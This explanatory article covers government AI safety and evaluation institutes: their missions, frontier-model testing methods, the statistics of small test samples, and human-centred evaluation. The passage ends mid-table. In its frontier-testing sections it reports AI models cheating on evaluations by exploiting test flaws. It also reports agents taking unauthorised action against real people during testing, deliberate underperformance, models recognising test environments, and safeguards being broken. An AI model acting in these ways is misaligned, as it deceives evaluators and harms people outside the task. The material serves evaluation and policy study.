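# Mission design for government AI safety and evaluation institutes

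## What government AI institutes are and what a mission decides

A government AI institute is a public body that mainly tests, measures or studies artificial intelligence systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, both called the AI Safety Institute. Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, the European Union and others followed. The institutes' names vary, and several governments have since changed theirs. All are meant to give public authorities technical knowledge of AI that they would otherwise have to get from the companies that make it.

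Governments agree less about what such a body is for. One may want it to find dangerous capabilities in the newest models. Another may want it to study how AI affects the people who live with it, to guard the state against attack, or to write technical standards that help domestic firms sell their products. This stated purpose is the institute's mission, which the staff use to decide whom to protect, from what, and what to drop when resources run short. The mandate is the set of tasks and legal powers that a government gives the institute to pursue the mission. A mandate can be much narrower than the mission. When the British institute began, its mission covered all of humanity, but it had no statutory powers.

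### Why governments built them

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew wide public attention to general-purpose AI models, which fit poorly with how governments supervise technology. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions about law or chemistry, and other companies build products on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so which models qualify changes with every major release.

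Most of the knowledge about these models sat with the companies that trained them. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) write in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that developers normally briefed officials about the risks until the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. A briefing covers what the company chose to test and report. In its institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government wrote that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

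Existing regulators were poorly placed to fill the gap because most of them supervise a particular use of technology, such as lending, medicines or aviation. A bank supervisor sees the lending tool and has little reason to examine the model underneath. Yet *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and every product built on it inherits them. Four in five of the governance bodies mapped in the paper had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Some tests also require secret information, because a tester checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon has to know what a weapon-builder needs to know. The UK government argued that only governments can run such tests.

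There was also a case for a standing body rather than a single inquiry, because an evaluation that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, stressed that nobody can reliably predict the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that users can extend a model with new tools after testing.

The British government acted first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards. The institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff in its first year.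 Japan set up its institute in February 2024. At about the same time, the EU opened its AI Office, which includes a safety unit, to carry out its new AI Act. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Canada launched an institute in November 2024.

Governments have continued to found institutes since then. On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council adopted the decision to establish one (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). The digital minister named the British institute as the model, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

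### What the first institutes had in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the fullest early description of these institutes. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together and finds that all three were governmental, technical and focused on the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers or responsibility for all of its government's work on AI. All three had stayed small, with fairly little procedure, which Araujo, Fort and Guest believe helped them hire well and keep pace with the technology.

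Araujo and colleagues sorted the work into three functions:

- **Research** builds knowledge about how to test AI systems and make them safer. It was mostly empirical, with experiments on real models.
- **Standards** work turns that knowledge into guidelines and shared procedures for companies and other governments to follow.
- **Cooperation** connects the institute with developers, universities, civil society and its counterparts abroad.

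All of these involve evaluation, which is structured testing of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model or stop the model from acting outside its instructions. For example, the model may refuse certain requests, a filter may block certain answers, or the company may monitor use. A tester might give a model a series of hacking exercises to measure its skill, then test its safeguards by trying to trick it into answering requests it would normally refuse. The two results mean different things, because a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a less capable one with none, at least until somebody breaks the safeguards.

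There is less agreement about what should follow from a result. Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as tests that should lead to predefined actions, depending on whether a model passes. This requires a risk threshold, which is a predetermined level of capability or harm that triggers a particular response. For instance, a government could require a developer to delay release if its model can break into a defended network without human help. In 2023, however, the UK government defined an evaluation as something other than a pass/fail test. Practice elsewhere looks closer to the British definition. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and the great majority specified a kind of test but not what would count as failure.

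The 2024 analysis describes very young organisations, and much of it is based on their plans. Three bodies with the same label were already doing rather different jobs. Only the British institute had by then published substantial work on specific evaluations. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use tests from abroad.

The British and American institutes have since moved further apart. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the British institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The American one still receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The word "safety" has also become rarer in the names of these bodies. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The American one became the Center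 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The international network of institutes dropped the word in late 2025.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests of AI, treats the British and American changes as part of a retreat. It argues that they had separate causes but that both moved away from checking for catastrophic risk before release as the main public purpose. An institute's name is weak evidence of its daily work, though. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment and control among its research subjects, meaning methods to keep AI systems in line with human intentions and under human command. CAISI has a part in the US administration's plans for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move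 to White House*. The institutes' public justification has clearly changed, but it is harder to tell from outside how much their tests have changed with it.

### Regulators, funders and private evaluators

Most government AI institutes can only test, report and persuade, whereas a regulator can order a company to do something and penalise it for refusing. The UK government wrote in its institute's founding paper that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. That body, the AI Office, is a regulator that also does an institute's work.

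A research funder chooses among proposals and pays other people to carry them out. Institutes often do some of this. The British institute runs grant programmes, and the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes how Canada's institute runs investigator-led projects through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. But grants suit questions that can wait. An institute also needs its own staff who can start work when a developer offers a new model for testing weeks before release.

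Private evaluators come closest to government institutes in their daily work. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes them as typically non-profits that specialise in one kind of test. A few were testing frontier models before any government was. A state institute can draw on classified knowledge that private evaluators lack, and it may also gain access more easily. Araujo and colleagues thought government status had probably helped institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused could expect tougher rules later. This is a conjecture about companies' motives, and it assumes that the government might really legislate.

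### Five questions, and one phrase that answered them

Anyone who drafts a mission has to decide whom the institute protects and from which harms, which AI systems it covers, what functions it performs, and what it gives up under pressure. The wording can settle these questions even if nobody discussed them. For example, the British institute's 2023 mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

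The phrase covered protecting humanity as well as the UK, and the UK government accordingly promised to share results with other countries where developers would deploy the models, as far as it could do so safely. The US position was narrower. In an account of the international network's discussions, NIST (2026) wrote that its centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

Surprise was an odder choice of harm, because it is a state of ignorance, and people can suffer a great deal from things that surprise nobody. Software that wrongly refuses benefit claims year after year does steady damage, yet an institute that exists to minimise surprise has little reason to study it once the fault is known. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) complains that the new institutes look only at frontier models and a short list of severe risks, while systems that allocate welfare or score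 the risk to children go almost unexamined. "Only" is too strong, since the Government of Canada's page on its institute's aims, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, names impersonation and fraud among the institute's concerns. The complaint is still a strong criticism of the priorities that a mission to minimise surprise encourages.

The word "advances" directed the staff towards the newest systems. The government also allowed work on narrow AI, built for one task, if its potential for harm was high, and on both openly released models and those kept behind a company's controls. Software already used in a benefits office or a school would seldom qualify.

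The institute's functions followed almost directly from its mission to avoid surprise. Avoiding surprise requires "early warning", the term the UK government used for what evaluations should provide. The government added research because existing tests might miss things, and information exchange because warnings have to be passed on. The mission did not call for a power to stop releases. If it had been to *prevent* harm, ministers would have found it much harder to explain why the institute had no say over them.

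The founding paper did not say what should give way. It listed four areas for early evaluations without ranking them: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could use, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. In practice, some topics came first. In May 2024 the institute reported on its tests so far, and the areas, as Araujo and colleagues quote them, were cyber-attacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and users' attempts to get round safeguards. Privacy, systemic discrimination and trust in institutions, which the founding paper had listed as effects on society, are missing. One update is thin evidence about a whole programme, and the institute has since published large experiments on how AI persuades people. Still, the areas that came first were those where a sudden advance would be most alarming, which is roughly what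 the phrase would suggest.

The AI Security Institute now gives its mission as "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The mission no longer mentions surprise, so a familiar risk counts as much as a new one, and its direct audience has narrowed from humanity to governments. A manager still cannot tell from the wording which of two projects to cancel. France's institute offers practical advice on that point in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It says that before testing, evaluators with limited time and money should work out which decision the result will inform, for whom, and what finding would change the next step.

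### Four missions that compete

Most answers to the five questions fall into one of four patterns, which differ in what the staff do first, what they produce, and whose help they depend on.

| Mission | First priority | Typical product | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk | Severe risks from the most capable models, ideally found before release | Evaluation report on a new model | Developers who grant early access |
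| Human-centred | Effects of AI on people's safety, rights and welfare in real use | Field test, a study in the setting where people use the system | Hospitals, agencies and firms that open their doors and data |
| Security | Hostile or criminal use of AI, and attacks on AI systems | Threat assessment, often confidential | Intelligence, defence and police expertise |
| Standards and competitiveness | Measurement methods and standards that spread AI and strengthen domestic industry | Guideline, benchmark or technical standard | Companies and standards bodies that adopt the work |

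No real institute fits just one row. The British institute's founding paper has material for all four: tests for loss of control, studies of discrimination, help from the defence and security community, and the hope that safer AI would speed up adoption in the UK. Germany's institute has "safety and security" in its name and has two parent ministries, for digital affairs and the interior, as Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) records.

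Such mixtures are easy to write down, but they later cause conflicts in everyday work. A biologist who spends a month testing an unreleased model can't spend that time writing the guideline that would let others run the same test. A developer that shares a model in confidence may be slower to do so again if the institute then publishes a study of how the developer's products affect users. Security officials may want to keep secret a finding that a standards team needs to publish.

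## Testing frontier models for severe risks

An institute with a frontier-risk mission works in bursts. When a developer offers access to a new model, staff may have only a few weeks to test it, and they must then report to the developer and ministers on what the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, describes how the institute runs such a test.

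### Choosing the harms

Testing is risk-based when most of the effort goes where likelihood multiplied by severity is highest. Analysts can estimate both numbers for card fraud from past cases, but there are no past cases of an AI-assisted pandemic. Suppose they agree that such an attack would kill 100,000 people but can't tell whether its yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. The expected toll is then either 100 deaths a year or one death every ten years. An institute could justify a whole team of biologists at the higher figure, but hardly even one biologist at the lower.

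AISI's rule of thumb was to focus on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and to favour work that needed government expertise and that nobody else was doing. This led it to much the same risks as its first tests had covered, including hacking and chemical and biological misuse, while another team worked on effects on society. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI applied the same reasoning to loss of human control, which it called uncertain but severe enough to deserve close attention.

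The institute also has to choose which models to test. AISI picked those likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with the computing power used to train them as a rough guide. It admitted that this could miss other dangerous systems.

Severity alone is a poor basis for choosing which risks to test, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe. Staff also need a way to exclude scenarios with no plausible path from the model to the harm.

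### From a harm to a measurable task

In the next step, which AISI calls risk modelling, staff trace how a model's capabilities could lead to real-world harm. They ask who would attempt an attack, what stops them today, and which of those obstacles a model could remove.

The likelihood that someone will use a model to cause severe harm is unknown, but it depends on three things. Someone has to want to cause the harm, get the model to cooperate, and receive help good enough to turn failure into success. Evaluations can't measure the first, which is a question for intelligence services. Safeguard tests help assess the second, and capability tests the third. A tester who finds that a model gives no useful help can therefore conclude that it adds little danger by that route, without estimating how many people want to try.

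Testing the harm itself would often be dangerous, so staff use proxies, such as a harmless procedure that takes similar skills, and ask experts in the field whether the proxy is fair. The tasks also have to fit the imagined attacker. If that attacker is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations. AISI also found that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area doesn't mean a model will score low in the others.

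AISI's 2024 plan sorted the tests into three tiers:

- **Light** tests are automatic. The model answers questions or works through exercises, and software marks the results. A round takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- **Standard** tests follow if the first round suggests a worrying jump over earlier models. Staff spend another week or two adapting their methods to the model and reading its successes and failures closely.
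- **Elevated** tests bring in outside experts to probe the model at length, and sometimes volunteers to try a task with its help. They can take several weeks.

Tiered testing reserves scarce experts for the models that seem to need them, but if a lower-tier test misses a real danger, nobody orders the higher-tier one. AISI called it an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for those from a higher one.

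Because time is short, AISI writes the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before it receives the model. Researchers in other fields call this preregistration. This practice also makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation of the results.

### Getting the model's best performance

A low score may mean that the model lacks a skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. Determined attackers will keep trying, so an institute has to find out the most the model can do, a step known as elicitation. Staff reword their instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it try again after an error. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which two weeks of work on a scaffold raised a model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points, with no change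 to the model itself.

Test results also depend on the computing budget. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes as it works. Caps keep tests affordable and comparable, and according to AISI they once had little effect on results because most models got stuck early and gained nothing from a longer run. Newer models keep improving as they run longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that higher caps change both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. The news site The Decoder reports that they increased success by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks. An institute therefore has to choose between a low cap, which allows fair comparison with older models, and a high one, which comes closer to what a well-funded attacker could get.

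Scores can also be too high. This can happen when staff tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps two separate sets of tasks. A harder problem is that a model may complete a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found this in all of its capability evaluations. NIST describes the same problem at the US centre, then called CAISI, which built a tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating. A success rate from an agent test is hard to trust until somebody has checked how the model succeeded.

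Good elicitation can itself be dangerous. In 2026, AISI tested what seven models could do for a capable attacker. It carried out 122 runs on two simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during these tests. Earlier, when the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, the UK government had announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. AISI pointed out that the models are not available to the public under these test conditions. But an institute that removes a model's safeguards for testing has to supply its own, and AISI has since changed the security of its test environment.

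### Safeguards, baselines and the report

AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, each time with a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, so models now differ only in how much effort this takes. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the safeguards of one system and more than 7 hours to break those of another released six months later.

The comparison covers requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found safeguards in other areas much easier to break. It also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The strength of safeguards seems to depend mainly on how much work the developer put into them. An institute therefore can't infer how strong a new model's safeguards are from how capable the model is, or from the developer's record in another area.

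Raw scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. AISI gave its biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38%, and its chemistry questions to a similar group, who scored 48%. A model that scores 50% on either set has therefore done better than the experts. The usual baseline for hacking tasks is the time a human expert needs. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main set and relies on estimates for the rest.

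Earlier models are the other baseline. Using them takes few resources, but the comparison is fair only if staff worked as hard to get the best performance from the old model as from the new one.

The results go first to the developer and the government, if possible in time for the developer to strengthen the safeguards before release. AISI hoped to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, though who then acts is a separate question. The public gets less information because many results contain sensitive material, as AISI explained in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (2024).

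### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a mock computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The Decoder reports that it has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts without any passwords and has to work its way through the network to a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

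Short hacking exercises test one skill at a time, whereas in the range a model has to keep a plan going, remember what it has found and recover from mistakes. Models still did badly at this in late 2025. In a different range with nine stages, they were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the first three stages but seldom completed the other two.

In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on a new model from Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving at the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. It could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial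 control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers there and did not really reach the industrial part.

A month later, AISI had tested a later version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 runs, though The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10.

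The networks were easy targets in that nobody was defending them and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. Research from outside government suggests that defences make a difference. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, found that current systems fell for decoy machines, left warning signs for defenders and gave inconsistent results when the same test was repeated.

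### What ten runs can show

Ten runs are too few to establish that the success rate doubled in a month, even if successes rose from 3 to 6, because luck alone can change the count substantially. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with the observed result. For small samples, the interval can be calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries.

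| Result on "The Last Ones" | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Later checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The limits in the first row are 7% and 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would have about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding three or more times in ten runs, and a model with a true rate of 65% would have about the same chance of succeeding three or fewer times. The range excludes rates outside those limits because they would make such a result even less likely.

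The first two intervals overlap widely, but overlap alone doesn't prove that the difference is luck. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, and the 20 runs contained nine successes in total, a gap of three or more successes between them would appear about 37% of the time. The runs on "The Last Ones" are therefore weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better, though it may well be, and its success on "Cooling Tower" also suggests that it is. To have an 80% chance of telling a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, a tester would need roughly 40 runs of each.

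What the April result does establish is that the attack is possible. One genuine success is enough for that, however wide the interval.

Failures are harder to interpret. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Ten failures therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 30% (26% exactly). A hundred failures lower the limit to about 3%, and a thousand lower it to about 0.3%.

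A small number of test runs can miss a low success rate. This matters most for severe risks, where even a small rate may be unacceptable. A model that succeeds one time in twenty has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a test. An attacker who can try 60 times without being caught has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

More runs cost money, particularly at 100 million tokens each, so AISI has released a tool that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise enough. Testers can also get more information from each run by counting the steps completed, as AISI does, or they can use many different tasks. Irregular, a private evaluation company, worked with OpenAI on *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and found that the new model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these are treated as a sample of similar challenges, the intervals for the two success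 rates are about 32–45% and 11–20%, which do not overlap. Using varied tasks also helps show how a model performs on different targets, which repeating one task cannot do. All ten runs on "The Last Ones" attack the same network, so the interval reflects chance differences between runs but not how the model would perform on other networks.

### Putting people in the laboratory

For biological weapons, the main fear has been that AI would help people with little training. A test of the model alone doesn't involve those people, and a model can answer questions about a task correctly without being able to teach someone to do it. The alternative is to measure uplift, which is how much more successful people are with AI than with the tools they had before.

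AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. The uncertainty interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the models very likely helped. But this result doesn't show whether a beginner could carry out the plan successfully.

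*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked without guidance on separate tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

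The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models produced no detectable benefit on this measure.

The trial had too few successes in either group to show whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio between the two success rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

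The finer measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

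Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less confident in it, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Some laboratory skills are probably easier to learn from watching someone's hands on video than from text. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that beginners would have struggled to notice.

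Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, and it is already dated because the participants used models from mid-2025 and developers have since released much stronger ones. The lasting finding is the gap between a model's performance on questions and its ability to get a beginner through laboratory work, so an institute shouldn't draw conclusions about biological attacks directly from a biology exam score.

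The gap may be much smaller in hacking, where the work happens on a computer and an AI agent can do it itself. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes agents that write and run attack scripts on demand, so the remaining difficulty for a beginner is partly installing the software. A model-only test on a cyber range therefore reflects the real danger more closely than one in biology.

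Human trials can't replace quick tests. Eight weeks in a laboratory is longer than most pre-release testing allows, and the next model may be out before the analysis is finished. AISI therefore uses occasional human studies to learn what level of capability should cause concern, and cheaper automated tests to track successive models against that level. This is sensible as long as somebody repeats the human studies, because a link between test scores and real success that held for the models of 2025 may not hold for those of 2027.

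### The case for putting severe risks first

The simplest argument for this mission is the severity of the risks. Societies can usually correct a faulty product after it has hurt some people, but they can't do that with a pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control. If the worst outcomes are irreversible, somebody should test for them in advance, even if they are improbable.

Another reason for governments to do this testing is that few others can. The UK government's claim that only governments can test for national security risks is convincing where the tester needs secret knowledge of weapons. It is weaker for hacking, where private companies such as Irregular run demanding tests. Even in biology, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts outside government, ran the largest public trial on novices. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association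 of AI developers. That funding is an argument for government testers. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, but each had a representative on the advisory board, and a government institute can study questions that developers would rather not pay for.

The third argument is that testing gives defenders early warning. Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the openly released models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can run an open model and cheaply remove its refusals. So when a new hacking skill appears in a closed model, defenders may have about half a year before it is available without a company's controls, and pre-release testing adds a few weeks. This is enough time to update software and warn companies, but hardly enough to pass a law. AISI used the April result to urge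 organisations to take basic measures such as regular security updates and better control over who can access their systems.

### Objections

Critics complain that frontier testing neglects everyday harms, such as wrongly refused benefits. Their complaint is stronger when risk is measured as likelihood times severity, because the likelihood of these harms is known. Defenders of the mission can reply that existing regulators know these fields, and that AISI does study AI's effects on society, including how many people turn to AI for emotional support. Over a third of the British public have used it for that or for company. The argument about regulators holds only where a regulator has the skill and money to examine the AI, and an institute's founders should check that before relying on it.

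Tests can also become too easy, sometimes within months. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main set of hacking exercises on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 nearly did. A test that a model always passes can't measure how much better the next one is. AISI's estimate of how fast these skills grow has also shifted. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend.

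The remedy is to keep building harder tests, which automation may make cheaper. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that assembles attack ranges from existing single exercises and has produced 1,148 ranges with 287 distinct attack chains. AISI is adding active defenders to its own ranges. Building tests is a permanent expense, and an institute that spends its whole budget on running them will soon have no useful ones left. Ministers can also learn something about the pace of AI progress when a test that was too hard in December is too easy by May.

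More troublingly, models may behave differently when they are being tested. If a model hid its abilities, a frontier test would fail when it was most needed. AISI confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, but by the end of 2025 it had seen no evidence of them attempting this on their own. It has tried to detect deliberate underperformance by reading a model's output and reasoning, and by examining its internal activity. Both methods became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. Models are also becoming better placed to recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the organisation's name and an operator's identity.

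A high score is still evidence of a model's ability once staff have ruled out cheating, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. A low score is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, and institutes should say so when they report one.

People may mistake a pass for approval. The British institute, AISI, has refused since its founding to call any system safe, and it wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for certification. But a company can still truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model, and many readers will take that as an endorsement. Disclaimers help a little, but publishing the limits of each result in numbers would help more. A statement such as "no successful attack in ten runs, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 30%" is hard to mistake for a safety certificate.

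## A human-centred mission: studying effects on people

Frontier tests do not show what happens when a benefits clerk, a patient or a voter uses an ordinary product built on the same model. An institute with a human-centred mission starts by studying the effects on those people.

### Three meanings of "human-centred"

Governments use "human-centred", or "human-centric", in at least three senses. It can mean protecting people AI already affects from harm to their rights or welfare, such as being wrongly refused a benefit. It can mean that people are able to use and overrule an AI system. It can also mean that AI should serve the public good, for example by shortening hospital waiting lists.

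Each sense requires a different study. For the first, staff would count wrong refusals. For the second, they might plant errors in an assistant's advice and see how many the clerks catch. For the third, they would compare waiting times. A system can do well in one sense and badly in another. A clerk who signs every refusal the assistant recommends provides human oversight on paper but does nothing for the people refused. A hospital tool can shorten the average wait and still work badly for patients who speak little of the local language. A mission should therefore state which sense comes first.

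All three senses appear in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to in November 2023. The governments wrote that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and safe "for the good of all". They listed human rights, fairness, privacy and "appropriate human oversight" among the issues to address, and noted that AI is already used in housing, employment, health and justice.

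The governments welcomed work already under way in international forums on the risks of daily life, but they wrote a separate agenda for frontier models that included evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and support for a research network. The human-centred language thus described the purpose of AI in general, while the specific plans for testing concerned frontier risk. Canada, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States all joined the declaration, so the shared wording doesn't show what any one institute does.

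Britain's early practice shows that such wording can have little effect on what an institute tests. In early 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute called its first major project "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems". "Sociotechnical" usually means that researchers study a technology together with the people and organisations around it. Yet according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the tests it ran that April covered only the usual frontier subjects.

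### What the wording changed in Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state, based on "a human-centric approach", in which developers and users maintain safety and fairness, protect privacy, and ensure security and transparency. The risks it covers include psychological and economic ones. Under this definition, a chatbot that treats some customers unfairly is a safety problem even if it could not help anyone build a weapon.

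This definition has affected whom the institute works with. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists twelve participating ministries and agencies, including those for health, agriculture and transport. It also has a working group with subgroups on healthcare and robotics. In spring 2026 the institute issued a guide to evaluating AI safety in healthcare, prepared with an industry working group led by the company Ubie (Japan Digital Health Alliance, 2026). An October 2025 report had widened the institute's studies from direct effects on users to effects on society, to prepare for impact-based evaluations.

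The institute's methods have changed less than its subject matter. The main products in the overview are guides for businesses on topics such as data quality, incident response and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). The working group draws mainly on the private sector, and the overview names no patient, worker or consumer organisations. The institute convened about ten companies to advise on its free testing software. In March 2026 it still listed its own capacity to evaluate AI as something to develop. Guides can reach far more hospitals than a small institute could test, but they protect patients only if the hospitals and their suppliers follow them.

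Japan's institute also wants to "drive innovation in the use of AI", which is close to the third sense of the word. Officials who hope a safety guide will make people more willing to accept AI have a reason to keep it easy to follow, but they may be less keen on a field test that embarrasses a supplier.

### Following one system into use

Suppose a welfare agency wants an AI assistant that reads benefit claims and recommends whether to pay them. Staff at a human-centred institute first have to decide whether this use is worth studying. It probably is, because the agency has 100,000 claimants, a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, and claimants cannot take their claims elsewhere.

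The staff then work out whom the assistant affects. Besides the claimants, these include the clerks who use it, the children who depend on the payments, and people who give up halfway through the form and so never appear in the agency's records. Advice charities will know about some of these people. *Under the radar?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, drew on interviews with 16 experts and a literature review. It found that affected communities had little part in designing or running evaluations, and suggested that governments could require more public participation. This would help in practice, because a claimant with three part-time jobs can point to problems that a programmer would not think to test.

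Ordinary users join the testing before any real payment is at stake. Volunteers file invented claims, and clerks process them with the assistant's help. This is the stage to plant wrong recommendations, because the clerks' review is a real safeguard if they catch nine in ten but mostly a formality if they catch two in ten.

A field test follows in the agency's own offices. The most informative design assigns claims at random to the assistant or the old procedure, so that a difference in outcomes probably comes from the assistant. A second clerk should check every refusal during the trial. Staff compare outcomes for different groups of claimants as well as overall, then take the results to whoever can correct any fault. The agency can retrain clerks who trust the assistant too much. Only the supplier may be able to repair an assistant that misreads payslips, and the ministry has to rewrite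 benefit rules that are ambiguous.

### How a good average can conceal a bad result

Imagine that the agency accepts wrong decisions for up to 4% of claimants, and that the field test produces these results:

| Claimants | Number | Error rate | People with a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
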